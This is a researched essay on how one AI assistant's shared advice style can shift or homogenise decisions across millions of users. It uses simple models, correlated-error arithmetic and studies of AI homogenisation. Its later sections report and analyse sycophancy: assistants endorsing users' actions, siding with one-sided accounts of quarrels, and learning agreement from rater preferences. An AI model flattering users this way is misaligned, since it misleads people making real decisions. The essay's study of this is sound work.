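# How one AI assistant's style of advice can shift the decisions of a whole population

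## How one assistant's habits reach millions of decisions

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them for office work, homework and programming, and also for advice on personal decisions, such as whether to see a doctor about a pain, move in with someone or sell shares. Many people ask the same assistant some version of "Should I quit my job?" on the same day. Their circumstances and the wording of the replies differ, but the same trained model generates all the replies.

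Like a person, an AI assistant can have an *advice style*, a steady habit in how it advises, such as encouraging, urging caution, agreeing or declining to choose, whatever the question. If a user writes that their job is miserable and they have no other offer yet, an encouraging assistant replies that quitting is worth the risk, while a cautious one suggests finding another job first. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an example of a reply the company wants Claude to avoid: telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

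An assistant's habits reach everyone who asks it for advice, whereas a friend's reach perhaps a dozen people. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the change as a centralisation in which a handful of models now do what used to be the job of many different consultants, though each exchange may feel special to the user.

### How many people ask

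OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI calls these its "collective" users, so the count probably includes products besides ChatGPT. Two months earlier, The Information reported that ChatGPT alone had close to 1 billion.

The share of that traffic that is personal advice is less certain. In November 2026, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times ("A.I. Is His Wingman") on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had shared with the paper. According to an account of Hill's report, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (Sky TG24, 2026) gives the same two figures. OpenAI has not published them.

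Anthropic has published figures on how often people ask Claude for personal advice, along with its method. Its researchers drew a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. Using an automatic classifier, they found that people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives in about 38,000 of these, or 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of the 38,000, work and career 26% (nearly 10,000 conversations), relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

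Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 15% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that ChatGPT's users seek advice two and a half times as often as Claude's. Anthropic excluded questions that asked for facts or for opinions in general terms, whereas OpenAI has published no definition of "life advice". Anthropic filtered its sample for unique users, while OpenAI's figure is a share of chats, so a person who asks about the same problem repeatedly may be counted each time. The two assistants also have different users, and Anthropic warns that Claude's are not a representative sample of the population.

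About 7% of all ChatGPT conversations deal with interpersonal problems (nearly half of 15%), while only 0.7% of Claude conversations deal with relationships (12% of 6%). Some of that tenfold gap may be real, but a good part of it probably comes from how each company defined its categories. Anthropic, for example, counts parenting separately from relationships.

Taking 15% of 1.2 billion also doesn't give a number of people, because one figure counts chats and the other counts users. But even a deliberately low guess shows the scale. If one weekly user in a hundred asked for personal advice in a given week, that would be about 10 million people.

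### A model of shared advice

What a steady habit does to all these decisions depends on how the advice relates to what people already thought. A one-line model captures most of it. Let x stand for how strongly a person leans towards quitting before asking, a for how strongly the assistant's reply favours quitting on the same scale, and y for where the person ends up:

y = (1 − w)x + wa

Here w is the *weight on advice*, meaning the person moves a fraction w of the distance from their own view to the advice. At w = 0 they ignore the assistant, and at w = 1 they adopt its view. Someone who starts at 1, hears advice at 2 and gives it a weight of 0.3 ends at 1.3.

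Two more terms describe the group as a whole. The *tilt*, b, is how far, on average, the assistant's advice leans to one side of the views people held before asking. The *spread* is how much people's choices differ from one another. Its usual measures are the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

Suppose that people's leanings follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that people resign only if they end up above 2. Without any assistant, 2.3% of people would resign, or about 22,800 in a million.

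**Case 1: the same tilt for everyone.** An assistant that encourages everybody equally gives the advice a = x + b. Put that into the model and it becomes

y = (1 − w)x + w(x + b) = x + wb

Everyone moves by wb, the weight w times the tilt b, so the average moves by the same amount and the differences between people don't change. With a weight of 0.3 and a tilt of a third of a standard deviation, the shift is 0.1 standard deviations. That raises the share of people above the line from 2.3% to 2.9%, adding about 6,000 resignations for every million people who ask.

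Nobody in this example has moved far. The extra 6,000 people were already between 1.9 and 2, close to leaving, and some might have left soon anyway. A cautious assistant has a negative tilt, and a shift of the same size in that direction lowers the share to 1.8%. An assistant that declines to choose and only repeats people's own reasons has a = x, which changes nothing unless people take the lack of an answer as a reason to stay.

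**Case 2: the same answer for everyone.** Now the assistant gives one answer, c, to all comers, whatever they thought beforehand:

y = (1 − w)x + wc

The term wc is the same for everyone, so it adds no differences between people, while the factor 1 − w shrinks the existing ones. The standard deviation falls to 1 − w of its old value and the variance to (1 − w)², which is 0.49 at a weight of 0.3. This fall in spread is called *homogenisation*. If the common answer equals the average view, the line at 2 is now almost 2.9 new standard deviations from the average at that weight, and only 0.2% of people cross it.

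The same thing happens, less intuitively, when the common answer favours quitting. If c is 1, one standard deviation towards leaving, the average rises by 0.3, but the share of people who resign still drops from 2.3% to 0.8%, because the answer makes the people who were most determined to leave less so. A single answer increases the number of people above the line only if it is above the line itself.

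**Case 3: each person's own lean, exaggerated.** Here the assistant picks up which way a person leans and goes further in that direction. Writing m for the average view, the advice is a = m + (1 + k)(x − m), where k measures the exaggeration. The model then gives

y = m + (1 + wk)(x − m)

The average does not move, and the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1 + wk. *Sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts warrant, may produce this pattern. Anthropic found it in 9% of its guidance conversations. With a weight of 0.3 and k = 0.5, the standard deviation grows by 15%, and 4.1% of people end up above the line, or about 41,000 in a million. People who leaned towards staying also lean that way more firmly, so anyone who checked only the average would find no effect.

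| | Average | Standard deviation | Share above +2 (resign) | Share below −2 (firmest about staying) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Same tilt, shift of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Same answer, at the average, w = 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Exaggerated lean, w = 0.3, k = 0.5 | 0 | 1.15 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

One formula covers all of these cases. If the advice is a = m + b + (1 + k)(x − m), the average moves by wb and the standard deviation changes by a factor of 1 + wk. Everyone gets the same push when k is 0 and the same answer when k is −1, while any positive k exaggerates people's differences from the average. A real assistant could well combine these effects. Adding a tilt of a third of a standard deviation to the exaggeration in the table raises the share who resign from 4.1% to 4.9%.

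These effects depend heavily on where the line falls. Suppose people acted whenever they were above the average, as they might with an everyday choice that splits the population in half. Exaggeration would then change nobody's decision, and neither would a common answer placed at the average. A uniform shift of 0.1 would still raise the share who act from 50% to 54%, or 40,000 more people in a million. That is many more people than the 6,000 extra resignations, but the proportional rise is much smaller, at 8% compared with 26% for the rare act.

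### Why one adviser differs from many

Friends' advice tilts too, but across a population their tilts can cancel out, while a single assistant's do not. Suppose that a million people each ask a different friend, and that the friends' tilts are typically as strong as the assistant's, a third of a standard deviation, but point in random directions. The average stays the same, the spread widens by half a percent, and the share who resign rises from 2.28% to 2.33%. If tilts of the same typical strength all point toward resigning, the increase is about eleven times as large.

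This comparison makes the friends' advice look less biased than it is if they share a bias. Parents, colleagues and career advisers in one country may all be similarly cautious about quitting. The fair baseline is then the *counterfactual adviser*, whoever or whatever the person would have consulted if the assistant did not exist. The assistant's effect is the difference between its influence and that adviser's. If an encouraging assistant replaces equally encouraging friends, and people give its advice the same weight, the average decision is the same as it would have been without the assistant.

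Very little is known about where people would have sought advice without the assistant. Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The company acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. It also reports that some users turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. These users may otherwise have had no adviser, in which case the assistant's entire influence on their decisions counts as part of its effect.

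The weight of 0.3 is also an illustration, and how much people defer to assistants is disputed. Anthropic cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that found people very likely to adopt AI guidance. The model also gives everyone the same weight, which is surely wrong. The effect on resignations will be larger than the table shows if the people nearest the line are the least sure of themselves and so rely most on advice, and smaller if they have already decided and only want help with the letter.

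The effect on the whole workforce also depends on how many workers consult the assistant. If only one in ten does, the rise in the share from 2.3% to 2.9% among those workers raises the share for the whole workforce by only 0.06 percentage points.

### Why small shifts matter at the extremes

Epidemiologists worked through much of this reasoning decades ago. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Geoffrey Rose (1985) distinguished the question of why one person in a population falls ill when another does not from the question of why one population has more illness than another. He compared the blood pressures of Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied about as much among the men in each group, but the whole London distribution was higher. A study could fully explain why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another without explaining why hypertension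 was common in London and absent among the nomads.

A modest change for everyone could therefore do more than intensive treatment of the worst cases. Rose calculated from American data that lowering blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury across the whole population would correspond to about a 30% cut in the deaths attributable to blood pressure. He also pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Each mother under 30 had a very low chance of bearing a child with Down's syndrome, but there were so many of these mothers that they had half of all such births.

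The same counting applies to advice if we replace the sharp cutoff at 2 with the more realistic assumption that everyone has some chance of resigning. A small increase in that chance among the many people who are only wondering about it can add more resignations than a large increase among the few who are desperate.

Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, tested the idea on standardised data from 52 populations in 32 countries. For blood pressure, body mass index, alcohol consumption and sodium intake, a population's average correlated strongly with the share of its people at the high extreme. Drinking is the closest of the four to a decision, and average alcohol consumption correlated closely with the prevalence of problem drinking. According to the review *Public mental health from an international perspective*, a reduction of only 15 millilitres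 a week in average consumption was associated with a considerable fall in problem drinking.

These data compare countries at one time, so they do not show that a single population shifts as a whole. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, argued that body weight does not change this way. Between 1990 and 2003, the average body mass index in Mississippi and the state's obesity rate rose together, with a correlation of 0.93. But the distribution also became more lopsided, as the heavy end stretched upwards while the light end hardly moved. Simulated distributions showed the same pattern. When the average and the number of extreme cases rise together, the cause can therefore be either a shift in everyone or a stretch at one end.

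A rise in resignations is not enough by itself to distinguish a uniform tilt from exaggeration. The share of people who are firmest about staying is more informative, because the two effects move it in opposite directions. In the worked example, a uniform tilt towards quitting lowers that share from 2.3% to 1.8%, whereas exaggeration raises it to 4.1%.

A cause that acts on everyone is also hard to detect by comparing people within the population. Rose argued that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing the sick with the healthy would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because both groups would smoke equally. Even when exposure varies, it can explain little about which individuals get sick. Marmot reported in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer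 deaths among British civil servants. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, but 95% of the deaths were among smokers. An assistant's tilt toward advising resignation could likewise raise the number of users who resign while explaining almost nothing about which ones do.

The drawbacks Rose saw in moving a whole population also apply to an assistant's advice. *Combating Disease Mongering*, an essay on the overselling of illness, cites his warning that such a measure exposes everyone to side effects while giving each person only a small chance of benefiting. An encouraging assistant gives the same nudge to a worker who should have left years ago and to one with no savings and a family to support. Whether 2.9% is better than 2.3% depends on how the extra 6,000 people in each million fare after they leave.

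## The case that shared advice makes choices and mistakes alike

An assistant can lean towards advising people to quit their jobs or to stay, and it can also be wrong about a fact that the decision depends on, such as how long people take to find a new job. If it underestimates that time, everyone who trusts the figure makes the same mistake in the same month.

One worry about shared advice is that errors from a common source add up, whereas independent errors would mostly cancel out, as the biases in different friends' advice can. The other is that people's choices become more alike, because an assistant tends to give a typical answer and many people accept it.

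### Why shared mistakes do not cancel

Suppose that n people estimate the same thing and that each person's error has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The variance of the total error is then the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

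[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

Adding people shrinks (1 − ρ)/n towards zero but leaves the separate ρ term unchanged. For a million people with independent errors, the typical error of the average (its standard deviation) is 0.001σ. If the errors instead have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the typical error is about 0.32σ, more than 300 times as large, and adding another million people would hardly change it. The average of just ten people with independent errors would be about as accurate. Even a correlation of 0.01 leaves a typical error of 0.1σ for a million people.

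Even modest deference to an assistant can produce a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors. If people's own errors are independent, and the assistant makes the same error with everyone, typically as large as theirs, then in the model y = (1 − w)x + wa the correlation between two people's final errors is w²/[(1 − w)² + w²]. This is exactly 0.1 when w, the weight on advice, is 0.25.

Each of these people was right to ask, because blending two imperfect judgements cuts a person's typical error by 21%. But the typical error in the average of all million people's judgements rises from 0.001 to 0.25 of what one person's error used to be. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly argued in 2021 that decision-makers who share an algorithm can do worse as a group, even when the algorithm is more accurate for each of them.

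The average error in people's decisions about quitting matters when those decisions affect one another, as they do in the job market. If some people overestimate how long a job search takes and others underestimate it, their errors roughly cancel and about the right number of people look for work. If they all underestimate it by a month, too many people look for work at once and many of them run short of money at the same time.

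As with tilts, human advisers may also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors, which already implies an average error of 0.32σ to 0.55σ in a large crowd. If assistants raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2, the average error would rise from 0.32σ to 0.45σ, which is a real loss but far smaller than a 300-fold one.

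Spiro also looked for signs that AI errors had already spread to people, using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, Spiro checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards those of AI models by more than the general movement towards the truth would explain. The estimated extra movement was 2.3% of the distance to the AI forecast, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its own estimate, so the result is only weak evidence that there was no effect. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them, unlike someone with a worrying pain and no doctor.

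### Why people accept the default

An assistant may make people's choices more alike even if it could tailor its answers to each person. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) present a model in which this happens because explaining oneself takes effort.

Each user has a taste θ, for instance how blunt they want a resignation letter to be. Tastes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σₚ. The assistant has access to this distribution but not to each user's θ, so if a user explains nothing, its default output is μ, the best guess of their taste.

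A user can improve on the default by writing a longer prompt, correcting a draft or giving examples. The assistant then combines what the user has conveyed with what it knows about people in general. On average, the output is

(1 − w)θ + wμ

where w is the weight that remains on the default. This is the formula for an assistant that gives everyone the same answer, except that users now choose w for themselves by deciding how much to explain.

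Users balance two losses. The loss from a poor fit is w(1 − w)σₚ² + w²(θ − μ)², the expected squared gap between the output and their taste. The loss from the effort of explaining their taste is −(λ/2) ln w, where λ is the weight on effort. This second loss is zero for someone who accepts the default (w = 1) and grows without limit as w approaches 0, because describing one's taste perfectly would take forever. Users may also do the job without AI, which gives a perfect fit but carries a fixed loss Γ.

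With σₚ = 1 and λ = 1, values that Castro and colleagues use in their illustrations, the 61% of users within 0.87 standard deviations of the average explain nothing and take the default. Someone one standard deviation out explains enough to lower w to 0.5, and gets output that is on average halfway back to the average. At two standard deviations, w is 0.22 and the output averages 1.57. If Γ is about 1.12, the roughly 5% of users more than two standard deviations out are better off doing the work themselves.

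If everybody uses the assistant, the variance of what they produce is about 0.53 times the variance of their tastes. Castro and colleagues prove that output always varies less than tastes in this case, and that it varies even less as explaining takes more effort. People with mild preferences give up the most. Someone at 0.8 cares a little about the difference, but not enough to write another paragraph, and so gets the same letter as someone at 0.

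If the default is off-centre, users who accept it take on the whole bias. Users on the other side of the average have more to correct, so they explain more and undo part of it. At λ = 1, about 40% of a small bias ends up in the population's average output. The bias in the population's output is generally smaller than the assistant's. It disappears if explaining or working alone takes no effort, and approaches the full bias if both take too much effort to be worthwhile. In Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023), Martin says that over time "any AI bias can actually turn into a societal bias". Retraining on AI output could add to the effect.

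A company might easily miss such a bias, because satisfaction ratings could stay flat while the whole population's output shifted. In the model, a small bias leaves users' total satisfaction almost unchanged, since the default gets better for people on one side of the average and worse for those on the other.

The model only partly carries over to advice. Castro and colleagues restrict it to tasks that users already know how to do, such as writing an abstract, and assume that users know their own tastes. People who ask whether to leave a job often ask because they don't know what they want. As in the model, though, explaining takes time. A person who types a single line instead of describing their savings, a partner's income and a bad back gets an answer suited to a typical person with that problem. Users in the model know how unusual they are, but a real user may not realise that their pension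 rules or visa make them an exception, and may accept a default they would otherwise have corrected.

Assistants can also make it easier for people to explain what they want. Some remember earlier conversations, and Martin suggests that assistants ask a few questions before answering or offer two very different versions. Any of these would preserve more of the differences between people.

### When the AI does the choosing

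In *The Basic B*** Effect*, Matz, Horton and Goethals had an AI agent choose on the user's behalf. The title alludes to the reporter Kashmir Hill's complaint that automated advisers seemed intent on making their user "a Basic B".

The data came from myPersonality, a Facebook application that ran from 2007 to 2012 and let users donate their profiles to research. Matz, Horton and Goethals selected 1,000 US users and, for each user, 110 pages that the person followed, such as those of musicians, newspapers or sports teams. These are the study's 110,000 real choices. The researchers used ten of each person's pages to describe that person and sorted the other 100 into 50 random pairs.

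OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked one page from each pair, in two versions. The generic agent received no information about the person and was asked only which page it would recommend following next. The personalised agent also received the person's age and gender, the ten pages set aside for it, and a profile of up to 20 lines that GPT-4o had written from the person's status updates. For the human baseline, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random, because the person had chosen to follow both.

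They measured distinctiveness by how few other people followed the chosen pages. They measured the range of a person's choices by how evenly the pages spread over topics and, separately, by how much the pages' followers differed in personality. The table gives each agent's difference from the baseline in standard deviations.

| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness from other people | −0.21 | −0.08 |
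| Range of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Range of followers' personalities | +0.12 | −0.09 |

Both agents favoured popular pages, but the generic one did so more than two and a half times as strongly. Personalising the agent therefore reduced the convergence between people. But it narrowed each person's range of choices, probably because the agent picked whatever was most typical of that person. For example, someone who follows nine rock bands and an opera house is likely to get another rock band. Columbia Business School, where Matz works, summarises the trade-off by saying that generic agents make everyone more alike, while personalised agents make each person more predictable.

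An assistant that remembers its users could do something similar with advice, though Matz and colleagues did not test this. If a person's earlier conversations were all about job security, the assistant might assume it matters most to them, even when they would gladly take a risk.

All these effects are small, and the baseline is weak. A random pick reflects the mix of things a person likes, but not which of the pair that person would have picked. In the dataset, 12,353 people followed Eminem and 69 followed Edith Piaf, and a person who likes both might well choose Eminem more than half the time. So some of the pull towards popular pages could be ordinary human behaviour.

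The researchers also dropped about 8,000 of the 50,000 choices because an agent, usually the generic one, failed to name one of the two pages. But the agents could only choose among pages the person already followed. An agent free to recommend any restaurant in a city could far more easily send everyone to the same one.

### Similar ideas from different people

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the broadest version of the argument in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They point out that schools, books and search engines also spread common ideas, but people have to absorb those ideas and apply them to their own situation, which changes the ideas in the process. A language model can also apply the ideas for them, providing a finished line of reasoning and its justification, and the same few models do this for hundreds of millions of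 people.

A career guide may tell its readers to weigh salary against satisfaction and leave the weighing to them, while an assistant can do it for them. People who would have drawn different conclusions from the same guide might then reach the same conclusion for the same reasons.

Sourati and colleagues also argue that the common answer leans towards the views and style of Western, liberal, well-off and highly educated men, because training data over-represents some groups. They grant that some standardisation helps, because people who share a language and conventions find it easier to work together. Their paper is an opinion piece that draws on other people's studies, most of which concern writing and expressed views.

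AI's tendency to make people's choices alike has been measured best in creative work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies comparing people who worked with AI to people who worked without it, and found that those who used AI produced more similar work. Publication bias did not explain the difference, which the conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts at about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334).

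The effect was strongest where people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. This suggests that the effect may also be strong for advice, since a question like "Should I move in with him?" is a clearly defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in the same analysis, the similarity also appeared in essays and artworks produced outside the laboratory and seemed to persist in tasks that people did later without AI. Both of these results rest on only a few studies.

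Individual work can improve while the collection as a whole becomes more uniform, so these results do not mean that people became less creative. The same happens in the correlated-error example, where each person is better off but the group is less varied.

### Does a second model give a second opinion?

A person who distrusts one assistant can ask another, but this doesn't help much unless the two make different mistakes. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, cites experiments on human advisers that found the same, and adds that people can be pressured into going along with a majority view.

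Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much models' answers differ. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated a similarity score between answers, which is 1 for identical texts. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

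The similarity scores are less striking against a better baseline. Random answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore measured the similarity between answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models. Some convergence remains, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

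Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Time as a river is a very old human metaphor, and nobody knows how many people would have used it. Models have been compared with people on other verbal tasks. Dolan reports that Wenger and Kenett gave 22 models and 102 people the same creativity tests and found the models' answers significantly more alike than the people's.

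When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor in ways designed to avoid clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. So the AI models can produce other ideas, but someone who asks a plain question is more likely to get the usual one. This fits the model of Castro and colleagues, in which variety depends on users making an effort.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares models with human readers. The study used 120 web documents in which readers had highlighted sentences for their own purposes, and asked 18 models to rank each document's sentences by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, where each reader or model picked 14, two readers shared about 4 picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared nearly 9.

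Some of this overlap arises because everyone tends to pick sentences from certain parts of a page. After a correction for position and length, the median pair of models still agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers, but 28 of the 153 pairs agreed less than readers did. Pairs from 2026 agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024, but the newer models in the sample were also larger and more often closed, so age may not be the reason.

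For someone seeking a second opinion, the most useful comparison is with asking the same model again. GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 for agreement with a fresh answer of its own and 0.203 for agreement with Claude Opus 5, so switching to another company's model reduced agreement somewhat, but not by much. However, only the models had an instruction to follow; the readers didn't. The researchers also used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's. When they selected both the same way, the gap between this pair of models and the readers halved.

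Highlighting has no right answer, so it can't show whether models make the same mistakes. Spiro tested this using 568 forecasting questions that had since resolved. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, averaging the forecasts of two such models reduces the typical error by only 6%, compared with 29% for two independent forecasters.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share a bias. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both say 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors simply because they are scored against the same outcomes. Human forecasters' errors on the same questions would be partly correlated for the same reason, and the human range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from other research. The three models are also about two years old.

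Two studies come closer to personal advice, and they reach different conclusions. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compares replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with popular human replies to 1,280 situations from Reddit. An AI judge sorted the replies into five roles. Depending on the model, it classed 91.3% to 99.8% of the AI replies as "Healer", a role that mainly reassures, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The human replies varied more between comfort, challenge and practical help. The size of the gap changed with other judges, but the models still had a higher share of Healer replies than people did.

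In *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), four models sorted 11,565 posts about relationships into 70 categories, and all four chose the same category for 17.8% of them. Requiring all four to agree is a strict test. If one category is the obvious choice and each model independently picks it 65% of the time, all four will pick it together in about 18% of cases. Even where the four models agreed that a post described harm, they used nine times as much hedging language as the forum's top-voted comments. The models may therefore disagree about what is wrong in a relationship and still give advice in much the same style. If so, a second assistant would be more useful for checking a diagnosis than for getting a different style of advice.

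### From texts and tastes to decisions

Choices about metaphors, Facebook pages and highlighted sentences are very different from the decision to leave a partner. People put little thought into a metaphor, and nothing happens if it is a cliché. They may think about a major decision for months and talk to several people, and an assistant's reply is one influence among many. The user can also ignore the reply, whereas the agents in the Facebook study chose without asking anyone.

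Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, give the best answer so far to this objection, because they measured what people chose. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks from economics research, such as dividing money between investments, forecasting the stock market or deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some, chosen at random, then discussed the decision with an AI chatbot before everyone made a final choice.

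The chatbot brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Counting only changes that were at least marginally significant, the gap narrowed in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened in one. It narrowed about as much in tasks that depended on personal preference as in those with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would drive the two groups apart.

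This is good evidence that AI advice can make real choices more alike, but it has limits. The measure is the distance between two groups' averages, so people within each group could still differ as much as before. The decisions took minutes and had small stakes. The comparison group had no adviser, and advice from friends or whoever else people would have consulted might have narrowed the gap too.

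Some of the convergence was also an improvement. In tasks with a correct answer, participants who used the chatbot became more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. This leaves open whether their remaining errors became more correlated. In the example with a weight of 0.25, each person's typical error fell by 21% while the average error of the million people grew 250-fold. Scoring participants one at a time would show the improvement but not the shared error. Detecting the shared error would require comparing participants' mistakes to see whether people who had used the same chatbot were wrong in the same direction.

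## The case that an agreeable assistant pushes people further the way they already lean

The 82.3% of researchers who expected AI advice to drive people apart in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had some reason to think so. Assistants tend to agree with whoever is asking, and on this view that sycophancy is the shared habit to worry about. An assistant might tell a worker who can't stand their job any longer that leaving would be brave, and tell a colleague who thinks leaving would be reckless that staying is wise. The same disposition pushes the two in opposite directions, as in the model's exaggeration case, where the average stays the same and both extremes grow. The replies can still be alike in manner, since both reassure.

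But agreement affects a decision only if the assistant goes further than the person did, makes them surer of what they already thought, or replaces someone who would have disagreed. If the assistant's view simply matches the person's (a = x in the model), the person ends up where they started.

### Why assistants learn to agree

Companies first train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust it, partly using people's ratings of its replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward when they train the assistant. Most of these ratings capture what people like in the short term, before anyone knows how the advice turned out. If raters like agreement, the assistant earns more reward for agreeing.

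A slight preference among raters can train an assistant to strongly favor agreeable replies. If raters choose an agreeable reply over an equally good but franker one 55% of the time, the standard model of such comparisons gives the agreeable reply a reward advantage equal to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With β = 0.1, an assistant that used to give the two replies equally often would give the agreeable one 88% of the time.

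Developers now also train assistants on text generated from written principles, which may counteract this but doesn't remove the problem entirely. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it still sometimes gave higher scores to replies that were more likely to distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions.

Another cause of agreement in quarrels is that the assistant hears only one side. People describe their own motives in detail and guess at the other person's, so even an adviser with no wish to please would often side with the person telling the story. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. In other conversations, it helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

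### How often they do it

Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 guidance conversations, but the rate varied widely by topic. It was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of the others. Users pushed back more often about relationships (21% of conversations, against an average of 15% in other areas), and Anthropic suggests that this helps explain the high rate of sycophancy there, but it can explain only a small part. If pushback were the only factor, a topic where 21% of users push back would have a rate of about 11%, barely higher than one where 15% do. Most of the gap must come from something else about relationship conversations, such as the one-sided accounts.

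An automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made all these judgements. It assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, hold a position when challenged, keep praise in proportion and speak frankly. Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset by hand. The grader also had only the user's account, so it could not determine whether a partner whom Claude called manipulative really was.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how often 11 models and human respondents endorsed something a user had done or was planning to do. On 3,027 general advice questions, human replies did so 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often on average. The 48% seems to be in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people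 describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

The 51% is much higher than Anthropic's 9% partly because Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose people who were in the wrong, whereas many of Claude's users presumably have a point. The gap on general questions is also less certain than it looks. The researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the user's action, which left 885 of the 3,027 for a typical model, though they report similar results under other definitions. The human replies came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments. Friends have a relationship to maintain, so they may be much more agreeable than strangers on a forum for judging people.

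### When both partners ask

Suppose Maya and Tom argued because Tom went out with colleagues on an evening when Maya was counting on his help with the children. Each puts 60% of the blame on the other. Their claims add up to 120%, and the 20 points above 100% measure how far apart they are.

Later that night, Maya and Tom each describe the quarrel to the same assistant in separate chats. It tells each of them that the other bears 80% of the blame. If both give this advice a weight of 0.3, each now assigns the other 66% of the blame, and the gap between their views has grown from 20 points to 32.

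| Whom each partner consults | Blame the adviser puts on the other partner | Blame each partner then puts on the other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 60% | 20 points |
| Assistant that goes further than they did | 80% | 66% | 32 points |
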